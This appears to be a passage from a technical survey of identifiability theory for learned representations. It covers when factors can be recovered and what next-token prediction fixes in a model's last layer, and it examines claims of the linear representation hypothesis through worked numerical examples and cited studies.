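The assumption that different factors change the observation in perpendicular directions comes from Gresele and colleagues' independent mechanism analysis. According to Simon and colleagues, the original version ruled out certain spurious solutions, and later work proved identifiability for restricted classes of generator. Their own theorem covers a wider class and shows that the factors can be recovered up to their order and an invertible function of each.

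Requiring the coordinates to be at right angles is not enough to identify the factors. For example, we can describe a ball's position on a field by two coordinates along the sides, or by a distance and a direction from one point, and both descriptions meet this requirement. Simon and colleagues choose the coordinates along the sides because all combinations of them can occur. But on a round field, the same rule would lead to distance and direction from the centre.

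An additive decoder generates x = g₁(z₁) + g₂(z₂). It might describe two objects that never overlap, each contributing its own pixels. The factors don't interact in this generator (∂²x/∂z₁∂z₂ = 0), and rewriting it in terms of blends of the factors would usually introduce an interaction. But if g₁ and g₂ are linear, the generator remains additive when the factors are rotated. Additivity can therefore recover the factors, up to order and an invertible function of each, only if g₁ and g₂ are sufficiently nonlinear.

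### Labels and tasks

Labeling a factor rules out any alternative set of factors that disagrees with the label. Tasks can rule out some alternatives without naming the factors. Suppose the correct answers to several tasks are weighted sums of the factors, Wz, and a network computes its answers as V r(x), where r(x) has as many coordinates as there are factors. If the network's answers are perfect, V r(x) = Wz. When there are at least as many linearly independent tasks as factors, r(x) must be an invertible linear function of z. The tasks remove the nonlinear distortion in f but leave the rotation undetermined.

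*Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (2022) shows that, for one class of models, a large degree of disentanglement is possible even when each example has far fewer labels than factors and the factors are still dependent given the labels.

### What text and captions could supply

In text, the preceding words are a natural auxiliary variable, because they affect which topics, tenses and moods come next. With k = 2, 10,000 concepts would need 20,001 suitably different contexts, which a large body of text plausibly contains. Several identifiability theorems allow correlated factors, as Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, so correlation between concepts is not a problem in itself. But whether concepts are independent given the context is untested, and it seems doubtful for closely related ones such as politeness and formality.

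The iVAE theorem also requires continuous observations, and text is discrete. Khemakhem and colleagues claimed that their result covered discrete data, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Their experiments still suggest that the factors can be recovered from discrete data.

Captioned images come closer to the theory, with the image as x and the caption as u. Some models learn to match images with their captions, which is much like telling real pairs from shuffled ones. But if the matching score is a dot product between an image vector and a caption vector, changing both vectors by the same rotation leaves every score unchanged, so the scores don't determine a unique set of coordinates. We could also treat image and caption as two views of the same factors, as in *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019), but that seems less natural for short captions, which leave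 out most of what the image contains.

Text also contains near-minimal pairs, such as "The food is wonderful" and "The food was wonderful". These pairs can help even when the factors are discrete. When the four example sentences are equally common, we can't tell from single sentences whether the second factor is sentiment, s, or the product of tense and sentiment, ts. But changing "is" to "was" changes both t and ts, but not s. If we have pairs for every edit that changes one concept, then tense and sentiment are the only binary factors, up to order and sign, for which each edit changes exactly one factor.

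Ordinary next-token training does not mark which sentences form a pair or reward the model for keeping a coordinate fixed between them, so it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. No one has tested whether it has a similar effect indirectly. Neighbouring video frames are a more plausible source of pairs, because they often share factors and their order is known.

Predicting the next token in many contexts also resembles performing many tasks. Existing theorems show that, under conditions on the final layer, next-token predictors agree with each other up to a linear map. Recovering the true factors even up to a linear map would also require the correct predictions to depend on human concepts in a suitably linear way, which is untested.

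### Assumptions that hold only roughly

None of these conditions is likely to hold exactly. Nelson and colleagues therefore count the factors as recovered if some allowed map brings the representation within ε of them for essentially every input. They assume that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, that the generator stretches or shrinks distances by a factor of at most 1 + δ, and that an autoencoder whose decoder has a similar limit reconstructs the data perfectly. The autoencoder then recovers the factors up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with a bounded error. ICA reduces the remaining ambiguity to order and sign, with an error of at most Kε + K′ε² for some constants K and K′.

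These bounds can be loose. For two training runs of the same model, the bound on their disagreement is proportional to √(2L + L²), where the later part of the network distorts distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The square root is about 0.14 when L is 1%, and still about 0.014 when L is 0.01%.

Nelson and colleagues also compared two training runs of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The average distance between the two runs' representations, as a fraction of their overall spread, was 0.219 after the best reordering of coordinates and 0.150 after the best rotation. ICA, which did not use the correspondence between the runs, reduced the distance from 0.219 to 0.202, a quarter of the improvement from the best rotation. For a pair of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of images, ICA achieved 59% of the improvement from the best rotation. These figures concern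 only statistical identifiability.

A test on images of cells gives more direct evidence about known factors. Differences between laboratory batches can hide the effect of altering a gene, so the team trained classifiers on some batches and tested them on others. The classifiers used decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time, so they are sensitive to rotation. The team first removed correlations between coordinates and equalised their variances. For the gene EIF3H, the classifiers then scored 0.724, compared with 0.725 after a further random rotation and 0.749 after ICA instead of the rotation. Guessing would score 0.5. The gain from ICA is small, but the random rotation gives a useful null baseline.

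Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure*, study a different kind of violation. Some earlier theorems split an observation into three parts and assume that the parts are independent given the factors. But in a chest X-ray, how deeply the patient breathes in may depend on their disease and affect many regions of the image, so the regions remain dependent even if we know the disease.

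If this violation is small enough compared with the gaps between certain values that distinguish the factors, the theorem still gives exact recovery up to an invertible map of all the factors together, which separates the factors from the noise but not from one another. For larger violations, it bounds the error in proportion to the violation's size. Separating the individual factors requires further assumptions, including independence and sparsity, and Li and colleagues prove this only in the exact case. Their approximate result therefore does not limit how much each recovered coordinate can mix different factors.

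### What a report of disentanglement should name

Most of these theorems assume that the model fits the data perfectly. A larger network may come closer to this, which could help recover the factors, but only when the other conditions already hold. More training data may help meet those conditions by adding new contexts, pairs or tasks.

A report of disentanglement should therefore name the supervision or inductive bias that could have produced it, as Guide Labs can with its labels. A higher parameter count is not enough unless it changes the supervision or inductive bias, such as how strongly training favours sparse mechanisms or a near-isometric decoder.

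Naming the assumption also makes the claim easier to test, because an identifiability theorem specifies which factors each coordinate should depend on. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether each coordinate depends on each factor when the other factors are held fixed, and counts how often the results differ from the theorem's predictions.

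## What next-token prediction fixes in a representation

Next-token training uses no concept labels, but it restricts what a model's last layer can contain. Under a fairly mild condition, two models of the same width that make exactly the same predictions have last-layer representations that differ only by an invertible linear map.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved this for GPT-2, BERT and any other model whose last step has the following form. The model turns the context x, which is the text so far, into a vector f(x) of width m. It also stores a vector g(y) of the same width for every token y in its vocabulary. (The letter g no longer stands for a generator.) The token's score, or logit, is the inner product f(x)·g(y), which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The model then turns the scores into probabilities:

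p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary.

### From equal predictions to a linear map

Suppose a second model has the vectors f\*(x) and g\*(y) and gives every token the same probability as the first model in every context. The proof has four steps:

1. Take two tokens, a and b, and divide the probability of a by that of b. Both have the same denominator, which cancels, so the ratio is exp((g(a) − g(b))·f(x)).
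2. The ratio is the same in both models. Taking logarithms gives (g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g\*(a) − g\*(b))·f\*(x).
3. Choose m pairs of tokens. Make the m differences between the first model's token vectors the columns of a matrix L, and do the same for the second model to get L\*. The m equations then become Lᵀf(x) = L\*ᵀf\*(x).
4. If L and L\* are invertible, f(x) = Af\*(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L\*ᵀ.

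The matrix A contains only token vectors, so the same A works for every context. A similar argument shows that the inverse transpose of A relates the differences between token vectors in one model to those in the other. Only the differences matter, because adding the same vector to every g(y) changes all the logits in a context by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The theorem covers a wide range of models because the two networks may differ in depth or architecture before the last step. But it only guarantees that the models agree with each other, a property Nelson and colleagues call statistical identifiability. The proof does not involve the factors behind the text.

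### Enough tokens and enough contexts

The proof needs L to be invertible. The diversity condition requires that the differences g(y) − g(y₀) from some fixed token y₀ span all m dimensions, and that the context vectors f(x) do too. A model of width m therefore needs at least m + 1 tokens. GPT-2 has more than enough, with about 50,000 tokens and a width in the low thousands at most. Roeder and colleagues add that randomly initialised token vectors would almost certainly satisfy the condition, although training could in principle push them into a lower-dimensional space.

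Without diversity, next-token prediction leaves part of the representation undetermined. Suppose a model of width 2 can output only "yes" and "no", and their token vectors differ by (1, 0). The first coordinate of f(x) determines the odds of "yes", while the second has no effect on them and could hold the tense, the square of the sentiment score or random noise. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about perfect token predictors, whose representations can still vary in any direction that doesn't affect the token probabilities.

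In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) extended the theorem to models without diversity by separating the part of the representation that affects predictions from the rest. Suppose a model has width 3, its context vectors use only the first two coordinates, and its token differences use only the first and third. Then only the first coordinate can affect a prediction. They call the number of such dimensions, here 1, the model's effective complexity. They proved that two models make the same predictions exactly when an invertible linear map connects the parts that affect predictions, even if the models have different widths.

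This result limits what we can infer about scale from the theory. Two models with the same predictions must have the same effective complexity, and a model that satisfies the diversity condition has an effective complexity equal to its width. If Pythia models of widths 128 and 5,120 both satisfy the condition, they cannot make identical predictions, so the theorem provides no map between their representations.

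### The freedom that remains

Any invertible matrix A gives another model with the same predictions. If we replace every context vector f(x) by Af(x) and every token vector g(y) by (Aᵀ)⁻¹g(y), the two changes cancel in the inner product:

(Af(x))·((Aᵀ)⁻¹g(y)) = f(x)·g(y).

For example, suppose a model of width 2 holds tense in its first coordinate and sentiment in its second. Its three tokens are "now", which is more likely in the present tense; "great", which is more likely in a positive review; and "the", which is neutral. The table shows one context before and after a change of basis with A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], which adds the second coordinate to the first.

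| | Original model | After the change of basis |
|---|---|---|
| Context vector | (1.79, 1.10) | (2.89, 1.10) |
| Vector for "now" | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Vector for "great" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Vector for "the" | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Logits of the three tokens | 1.79, 1.10, 0 | 1.79, 1.10, 0 |
| Probabilities | 60%, 30%, 10% | 60%, 30%, 10% |
| Probe weights that read tense | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Tense direction | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
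| Sentiment direction | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Cosine between the directions | 0 | 0.71 |

The angle between the tense and sentiment directions changes from 90 to 45 degrees, but the model's behaviour stays exactly the same. Adding ten times the second coordinate, rather than adding it once, would raise the cosine of that angle to 0.995. Other matrices would make two overlapping directions perpendicular, as long as they are not parallel.

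If a linear probe with weights w recovers tense from f(x), a probe with weights (Aᵀ)⁻¹w still gives exactly the same value from Af(x). Similarly, steering by adding Av to Af(x) has the same effect on the output as adding v to f(x).

Whether a linear probe can read a concept can therefore be a property shared by every model that makes the same predictions. The predictions don't determine the angle between two concepts unless we also choose an inner product, the rule for measuring lengths and angles. Ordinary cosine similarity implicitly uses one inner product, and proposals such as the causal inner product use others. So if concept directions in the last layer of a larger model are closer to perpendicular, the model may have separated the concepts better, or the change may come only from a different linear transformation A.

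### Linear properties that all equally good predictors share

Marconato and colleagues asked which linear properties, if they hold in one model, must hold in every model that makes the same predictions. In one of their examples, a model is given the text "All roads lead to Rome" followed by a question about what language it is in. The model's answer depends on its representation of the text and question together. The model has the linear probing property if a linear probe on its representation of the text alone can reproduce the model's probabilities for the possible answers.

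When diversity holds, the all-or-none result takes one line to prove. If a probe with weights W works on f(x), and f(x) = Af\*(x), then a probe with weights WA works on f\*(x). Without diversity, the result still holds if the property depends only on the part of the representation that affects predictions.

Parallel directions have a similar explanation. The step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" if the log-odds of the first pair are proportional to those of the second in every context. This proportionality depends only on the predictions, so it holds in any model that makes the same predictions. But without diversity, the two steps need to be parallel only in the component that affects the predictions.

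Researchers often find such parallels in plots of the directions along which the vectors vary most. Marconato and colleagues find this surprising, because large distortions in the free part of the representation could dominate those plots. They suggest that diversity may hold in practice, or that training or architecture may keep the distortions small. Their theorem explains why equally good predictors would share linear properties, but not why any predictor has them.

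Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, tested the linear probing property in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. For tense, they trained a probe on the representation of a sentence to match the probabilities that the model gave to "past", "present" and "future" when asked for the sentence's tense. At the last layer, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the probe's probabilities and the model's, which is zero when they are identical, was about 0.02 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma.

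The larger model did better, which fits the claim about scale, but a comparison of two models from different developers is only weak evidence for it. The results also varied with the property and the wording of the question. The test compares the probe with the model's own answers, which may be wrong. Llama was poor at recognising subjective statements, but probes on its middle layers could approximately reproduce its wrong answers.

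### From predictions to concepts

Connecting the representation to the true factors requires an assumption about how the data arise. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) assumes a process that closely resembles the classifier. The factors z form a point on a sphere. Each class c has a vector v_c on the same sphere, and examples of the class cluster around it with density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), where a larger κ makes the cluster tighter. A generator then turns each z into a different observation.

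If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule makes the probability of class c given z proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). This has the same form as the model's own predictions, with z in place of the context vector and κv_c in place of the token vector. We can therefore treat the true process as the second model in the proof above, so f(x) must be a linear function of z. The theorem also requires enough well-spread classes, a representation with as many dimensions as z, and training that reaches the global optimum.

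In simulations with five dimensions and 100 classes, a linear map from the learned representation explained 99.8% of the variance in the factors. This fell to 82.1% with 20 dimensions, and to 65.5% with five dimensions but much tighter clusters. Reizinger and colleagues also trained classifiers on standard image benchmarks and used linear probes to predict the factors. For the horizontal position of a simple shape, predictions from the network's representation had a correlation of 0.99 with the true values, but predictions from the raw pixels already reached 0.92. For an object's viewing angle in another dataset, the correlation was 0.04 from the raw pixels and 0.93 from the network's representation, which is much better evidence that the network had learned to extract a factor.

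Continuous factors on a sphere are a poor description of text. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, use discrete concepts instead. A configuration c gives a value to every concept, such as present tense, positive and about food. It generates both the context x and the next token y, and once we know c, the context gives no further information about the token. Their theorem states that, under several conditions,

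f(x) ≈ A[log p(c | x)] + b,

where the brackets contain a list of log-probabilities, one for each possible configuration.

The representation in this theorem encodes how strongly the context supports each configuration. "The food was awful" is clearly in the past tense, but "They put the food on the table" could be past or present. A yes-or-no concept can therefore correspond to a continuous quantity, the strength of the evidence for it.

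The proof starts from Bayes' rule, which gives, for every configuration,

log p(y | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(y | c) − log p(c | x, y).

Averaging over the configurations that tend to go with token y turns the first term into a weighted sum of the entries in the list and the second into a constant for that token. The third is an error term. Liu and colleagues then compare tokens and invert the matrix of differences between them, much as Roeder and colleagues do.

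Liu and colleagues assume only approximate inversion, which allows some error in recovering the configuration from the text. They define ε as the probability that the best guess of the configuration is wrong, given the context and the next token, and let it shrink towards zero. They also require the tokens used in the proof to imply nearly the same distribution over configurations, which they admit is hard to verify, and log p(c | x, y) must hardly change when one of these tokens is swapped for another.

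The final requirement seems too strong. If it held for every configuration and context, then by Bayes' rule the odds between any two of the chosen tokens would be nearly the same in every context, so f(x) would barely vary. Liu and colleagues say they mean only the configurations relevant to a given text, but their formal condition covers every configuration.

The matrix A also need not be invertible. Twenty-seven yes-or-no concepts have about 134 million configurations, far more than the number of dimensions in any model discussed here. The representation is then a compressed summary of the list, and the theorem alone does not guarantee that we can read each concept from it.

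Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem on 27 concepts in Llama-2 and Pythia models. They found that each concept's probe lined up with that concept's direction much more than with the others. But they trained the probes on the same word pairs that defined the directions, and unrelated directions in a wide representation are nearly perpendicular anyway, so the pattern could easily appear even if the theorem were false.

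### When predictions are only close

Real models never reach the optimum, so the predictions of two models are at best similar. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that similar predictions do not guarantee similar representations. In their construction, each context vector is closest in direction to the vector of its most likely token. A second model assigns the same token vectors to different tokens and moves the context vectors to match. Both models give the same token the highest probability in every context, but tokens have different neighbours in the two representations.

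As the token vectors get longer, both models' probabilities for all but the most likely token approach zero. In a numerical example, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between the models from 0.89 to 0.0001. Yet the representations remained almost unrelated, with an average correlation of about 0.001 even after the best linear alignment.

Something similar happened when the team trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations. The truck cluster lay between the cars and the ships in one run, and between the cars and the horses in another. The two runs had nearly the same test loss, but the average correlation between their representations after alignment was only 0.55. Their predictions were not especially close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so this example shows only that models with similar test loss can have different representations.

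A stricter measure of closeness does give a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the logits of the two models directly, which gives unlikely tokens as much weight as likely ones. They proved that a small enough distance between the logits implies nearly linearly related representations. The KL divergence also limits this distance if every probability is at least some τ > 0:

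(logit distance)² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) × (KL divergence).

This bound is too loose to be useful. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and always gives each one a probability of at least one in a billion. No two logits within the model can then differ by more than 21, yet at a KL divergence of 0.001 the bound still allows each logit to differ between models by typically about 185.

The problem also has practical consequences. In the team's experiments, image models trained to copy another model's predictions by minimising the KL divergence could match those predictions but lose concepts that a linear probe could read in the original. Training them to match the logits instead preserved these concepts much better.

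Larger networks may come closer to the ideal case. Roeder and colleagues trained pairs of image models with 64 to 8,192 hidden units per layer, and the representations of each pair became more linearly related as the networks grew. More training data had a similar effect. In the 2025 experiments, widening small classifiers from 16 to 256 hidden units also made separate runs more alike. Both teams kept the width of the final representation fixed, so these trends can't be due to random directions overlapping less in wider representations, but they are evidence only of statistical identifiability.

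### Earlier layers and preferred solutions

The theorems apply only to the last layer. At an earlier layer, we could apply even a nonlinear invertible function to the representation without changing the predictions, if the later layers could undo it. Roeder and colleagues compared the four published sizes of GPT-2 and found, as they had expected, that the models' last layers were more linearly related to each other than three earlier layers were. Yet researchers often look for concepts in the middle layers. Valer and colleagues found that the more abstract properties were easiest to read there, and Liu and colleagues note that linear structure may weaken before the last layer.

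Training and architecture may also favour some of the equivalent representations over others. For instance, if a model always rescales its context vectors to length 1, A must preserve those lengths, and with enough different contexts only rotations and reflections do so. Angles would then be the same in every equivalent model. The matrix in the worked example would be ruled out because it changes the length of (0, 1) from 1 to 1.41. Many language models rescale their vectors this way but then multiply each coordinate by a learned weight, which can change the angles.

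Reizinger and colleagues proved a related result for networks that learn to recognise each training image individually. If the vector for each image's label has length 1, the network recovers the factors up to a rotation or reflection and an overall change of scale.

A penalty on the squared lengths of the vectors could have a similar effect. In the worked example, the change of basis raises the total squared length of the token vectors from 2 to 3, and that of the context vector from 4.4 to 9.6. Training with this penalty would favour the original model, although both models predict equally well. Rotations don't change any of these lengths, so the penalty would not favour pure coordinates over mixed ones.

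The optimiser might favour some coordinates over others. Adam, a common training algorithm, adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, so rotating the representation can change the course of training. Experiments are needed to test whether this makes each coordinate correspond more closely to a single concept, since the identifiability theorems describe the solutions that fit the data but not which one training will find.

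## What it means for a concept to be represented linearly

Next-token prediction can determine which concepts a linear probe reads from a model's last layer, but not the angles between their directions. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" covers claims about both. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. The most popular form of the hypothesis is that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space, which could mean at least five things.

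| Claim | What it means for tense |
|---|---|
| Constant displacement | Changing any sentence from past to present adds the same vector to its representation |
| Linear readability | One linear probe predicts the tense of every sentence |
| Steering direction | Adding one vector to the activations changes the tense of the output and nothing else |
| Additive sum | Each representation is a fixed offset plus a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature |
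| Subspace | Tense has its own subspace, which may need more than one dimension |

A looser version of constant displacement requires the same direction each time but allows different lengths. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) calls the looser version directional linearity and the stricter one additive linearity.

A representation can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. Suppose a model of width 3 stores (t, s, ts), where t is tense (−1 for past, 1 for present) and s is sentiment (−1 for negative, 1 for positive). A probe with weights (1, 0, 0) reads tense perfectly. But changing past to present adds (2, 0, 2) to a positive sentence and (2, 0, −2) to a negative one, and these vectors are at right angles. Adding their average, (2, 0, 0), to "The food was awful" gives (1, −1, 1), which does not represent any combination of tense and sentiment.

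Changing a concept can also shift a representation by a constant amount even when the concept is not linearly separable. Suppose a model of width 1 stores t + 3s, where t is the tense (−1 for past, 1 for present) and s is another feature equal to −1 or 1. Changing a sentence from past to present while s stays fixed always adds 2 to the stored value. But the four possible values are −4 (past), −2 (present), 2 (past) and 4 (present), so no single threshold separates the tenses.

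Readability also depends on how we define the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were right 62% to 75% of the time, while probes for whether it belonged to the current player or the opponent reached 99%. Colour depends on ownership combined with whose turn it is, much as ts combines t and s, so no linear probe can read colour from a code that stores ownership and turn separately.

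### Weekdays on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need several dimensions. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. A feature combining latitude and longitude, for instance, might split into those two as independent parts. To find candidates, they grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions. In some groups from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week or the months lay in order around a circle.

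If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, a linear probe can pick out each one, because each lies furthest out in its own direction. But the step from Monday to Tuesday points 154 degrees away from the step from Thursday to Friday, so "one day later" is not a constant displacement. The directions for Monday and Tuesday also have a cosine of 0.62, which a score based on cosines would count as entanglement, even though both days are values of the same factor.

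Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions like "Which day is two days from Monday?" When researchers moved the vector's position on the weekday circle to another day and replaced the rest of the vector with an average, the answer changed almost as much as when they replaced the whole vector, at least in the early layers. This is good evidence that the model uses the circle. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing.

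Engels and colleagues also found that "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the representation at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, about as far as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Steering along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted, but steering along a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one or two hours. The weekdays therefore look more like seven separate states, with time of day stored elsewhere.

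### One concept, two directions

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, connected displacement, readability and steering at the last layer. They define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. As before, f(x) is the context vector and g(y) is the vector of token y. The concept has an unembedding direction u if g(queen) − g(king), g(woman) − g(man) and all the other differences are positive multiples of u. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are then

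f(x)·(g(queen) − g(king)) = a f(x)·u, with a > 0,

so u can serve as the weights of a linear probe. A trained probe might also pick up accidental correlations, for example if most French text were about men, but u would not.

Steering uses a different vector, the embedding direction e, which is the direction in which f(x) moves when "He is the monarch of England" becomes "She is the monarch of England". Adding e to f(x) must raise the odds of feminine words, so e·u > 0. It must not affect any concept that is causally separable from gender, so e·u′ = 0 for the unembedding direction u′ of any such concept. Two concepts are causally separable if either can change while the other stays fixed. Gender is separable from the choice between English and French, for example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations.

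A causal inner product is a rule for measuring angles, ⟨u, u′⟩ = uᵀMu′, that makes separable concepts perpendicular. Park and colleagues proved that, given enough separable concepts, M converts each concept's probe direction u into its steering direction e = Mu.

To estimate M, they assume that the readings e·g(y) and e′·g(y) for two separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. Knowing that a random word is French, for example, should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption still leaves m free numbers in M. They chose M = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, but had no principle that singled out this choice.

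Using Σ⁻¹ amounts to whitening the token vectors, which removes the correlations between coordinates and gives every direction the same variance. Unlike ordinary angles, causal angles are also the same in all equivalent models. If an equivalent model has token vectors Bg(y), its covariance matrix is BΣBᵀ, and B cancels out of uᵀΣ⁻¹u′. However, the angles could match without the models having separated the concepts.

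### Is the orthogonality built in?

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words aligned with the concept's direction much better than the differences between random words. The exception was the relation between a thing and one of its parts. Most separable concepts were also nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product.

This last result may be partly circular, since the inner product is meant to make separable concepts perpendicular. The estimate of M could still have failed, because the team made it from the whole vocabulary rather than from the 27 concepts. But whitening makes right angles likely whatever the model has learned. For example, in a model with four tokens and a width of 3, whitening places the token vectors at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, unless they all lie in one plane. The difference between any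 two tokens is then exactly perpendicular to the difference between the other two, even if the tokens are meaningless.

LLaMA-2 has 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so whitening cannot force exact right angles. But random directions at that width typically have a cosine of only about ±0.016, so near-orthogonality is weak evidence of disentanglement. The overlaps are more informative. Under the causal inner product, the English-to-French direction overlaps with French-to-German and French-to-Spanish, but hardly at all with German-to-Spanish, which does not involve French. This pattern does not appear in ordinary cosines, although most separable concepts in LLaMA-2 are nearly perpendicular by that measure too.

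The steering experiments largely measure the same angles again, so they add less evidence than they seem to. Adding the gender direction raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king", as the theory predicts. At the last layer, adding ce to f(x) changes the log-odds of "King" over "king" by exactly c e·(g(King) − g(king)), which is c times the causal inner product between the gender direction and the difference in capitalisation.

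*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to concepts with no natural opposite, such as being an animal. The extended theory predicts, for example, that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". The paper reports support for the theory in Gemma and LLaMA-3, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning.

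Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found the same patterns for categories made of random words, and even for untrained token vectors. Words for joy were perpendicular to sadness rather than opposed to it. To see why in a simplified case, suppose whitening has made all the token vectors perpendicular and equally long, and each category's vector is the average of its members' vectors. Then the difference between the average of any subset and the average of the whole set is perpendicular to the average of the whole set. This is true of mammals among animals, and also of any random words within a larger set.

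Language models may represent hierarchies. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses co-occurrence statistics to predict how word vectors split into coarse categories and then finer ones, and reports similar splits in large language models. This explanation does not require concept directions to be exactly perpendicular.

### Which transformations a claim survives

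*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that a claim about a representation is incomplete until we say which transformations of the representation merely change how we describe it. These transformations form a group. The paper considers three groups of maps that turn an activation vector h into Ah + b.

| Group | Quantities that survive | Quantities that can change |
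|---|---|---|
| Affine: A is any invertible matrix | Dimension of a subspace; whether one subspace contains another; readability by a linear probe with an offset | Angles, relative distances |
| Similarity: A is a rotation or reflection, with uniform rescaling | Also cosines, leading principal subspaces and nearest neighbours | Lengths |
| Isometry: A is a rotation or reflection only | Also distances, the length of a steering vector and a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error | Individual coordinates |

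An invertible linear change of coordinates preserves whether a linear probe can read a concept from a representation, but it does not always preserve right angles between concept directions. The term "linear representation" can therefore refer to claims of very different strength in different papers.

Probe weights and steering vectors also transform differently, although computers store both as lists of m numbers. Yao and colleagues proved that, without an inner product, no nonzero rule for converting one into the other is consistent under every invertible A. The cosine between a probe and a steering vector therefore depends on which inner product is assumed.

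The model's architecture limits the choice of group. In attention, the step that adds information from earlier tokens to a token's vector, the model compares "query" and "key" vectors by their inner products. In the standard version, we can multiply every query by an invertible matrix and every key by that matrix's inverse transpose without changing any output, so the angles between keys are not a property of the function the model computes. This change does not affect the vectors that pass between layers, so it is no objection to measuring angles between those vectors.

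One reply is that a trained model has one set of parameters, and its angles are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they would want evidence that the angles recur across training runs before anyone generalizes beyond that model. Comparing angles across model sizes would then need several runs at each size.

### A hypothesis that is hard to refute

Lee and colleagues object that researchers rarely state the hypothesis in a form that evidence could refute. The strong version, that all features are linear directions, is testable, and they count the weekday circle among its counterexamples. Anyone can defend the weak version, that some features are linear directions, against a counterexample by replying that the feature wasn't one of them.

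One proposal is that each claim of linear representation should name a model, a layer, a feature and a distribution of inputs. The feature is linearly represented if some linear function of the activations predicts it with an error below a stated tolerance. To show that the model uses the representation, one must also change the representation and observe the corresponding change in the output.

The proposal would make it harder to support a claim about one layer with a result about another. Park's theorems, for example, cover only the last layer. The proposal also makes claims of readability falsifiable, but its first condition applies to only one feature at a time. The rotated and slanted codes for tense and sentiment both satisfy it with no error.

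### Does generalising to new combinations require separation?

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, give an argument for perpendicular directions that doesn't begin by choosing a suitable inner product. A vision model might see many cats on people during training but no people on cats, and we would still want it to recognise both in the rarer picture. Their main theorem has four premises:

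1. The encoder is fixed, and a linear probe can read each of k yes-or-no concepts from its output.
2. Gradient descent trains the probes on some of the 2ᵏ combinations, using the logistic loss. The permitted training sets are either all sets of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, or all sets made up of one combination and the k others that differ from it in one concept.
3. Whichever permitted set we use, the probes classify every combination correctly.
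4. The probes also give the same probabilities whichever permitted set we use.

It follows that each representation is a sum of one vector per concept, and that the displacements for different concepts are perpendicular.

With the slanted code, (t + 0.6s, 0.8s), a tense probe can misclassify a sentence left out of its training data. Suppose we train the probe on every sentence except "The food was wonderful". On separable data like this, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin. The closest pair of present and past sentences is "The food is awful" at (0.4, −0.8) and "The food was awful" at (−1.6, −0.8), so the boundary runs halfway between them, where the first coordinate is −0.6. The missing sentence lies at (−0.4, 0.8), on the present side of the boundary, so the probe wrongly classifies it as present tense. With the clean or rotated code, the probe classifies it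 correctly.

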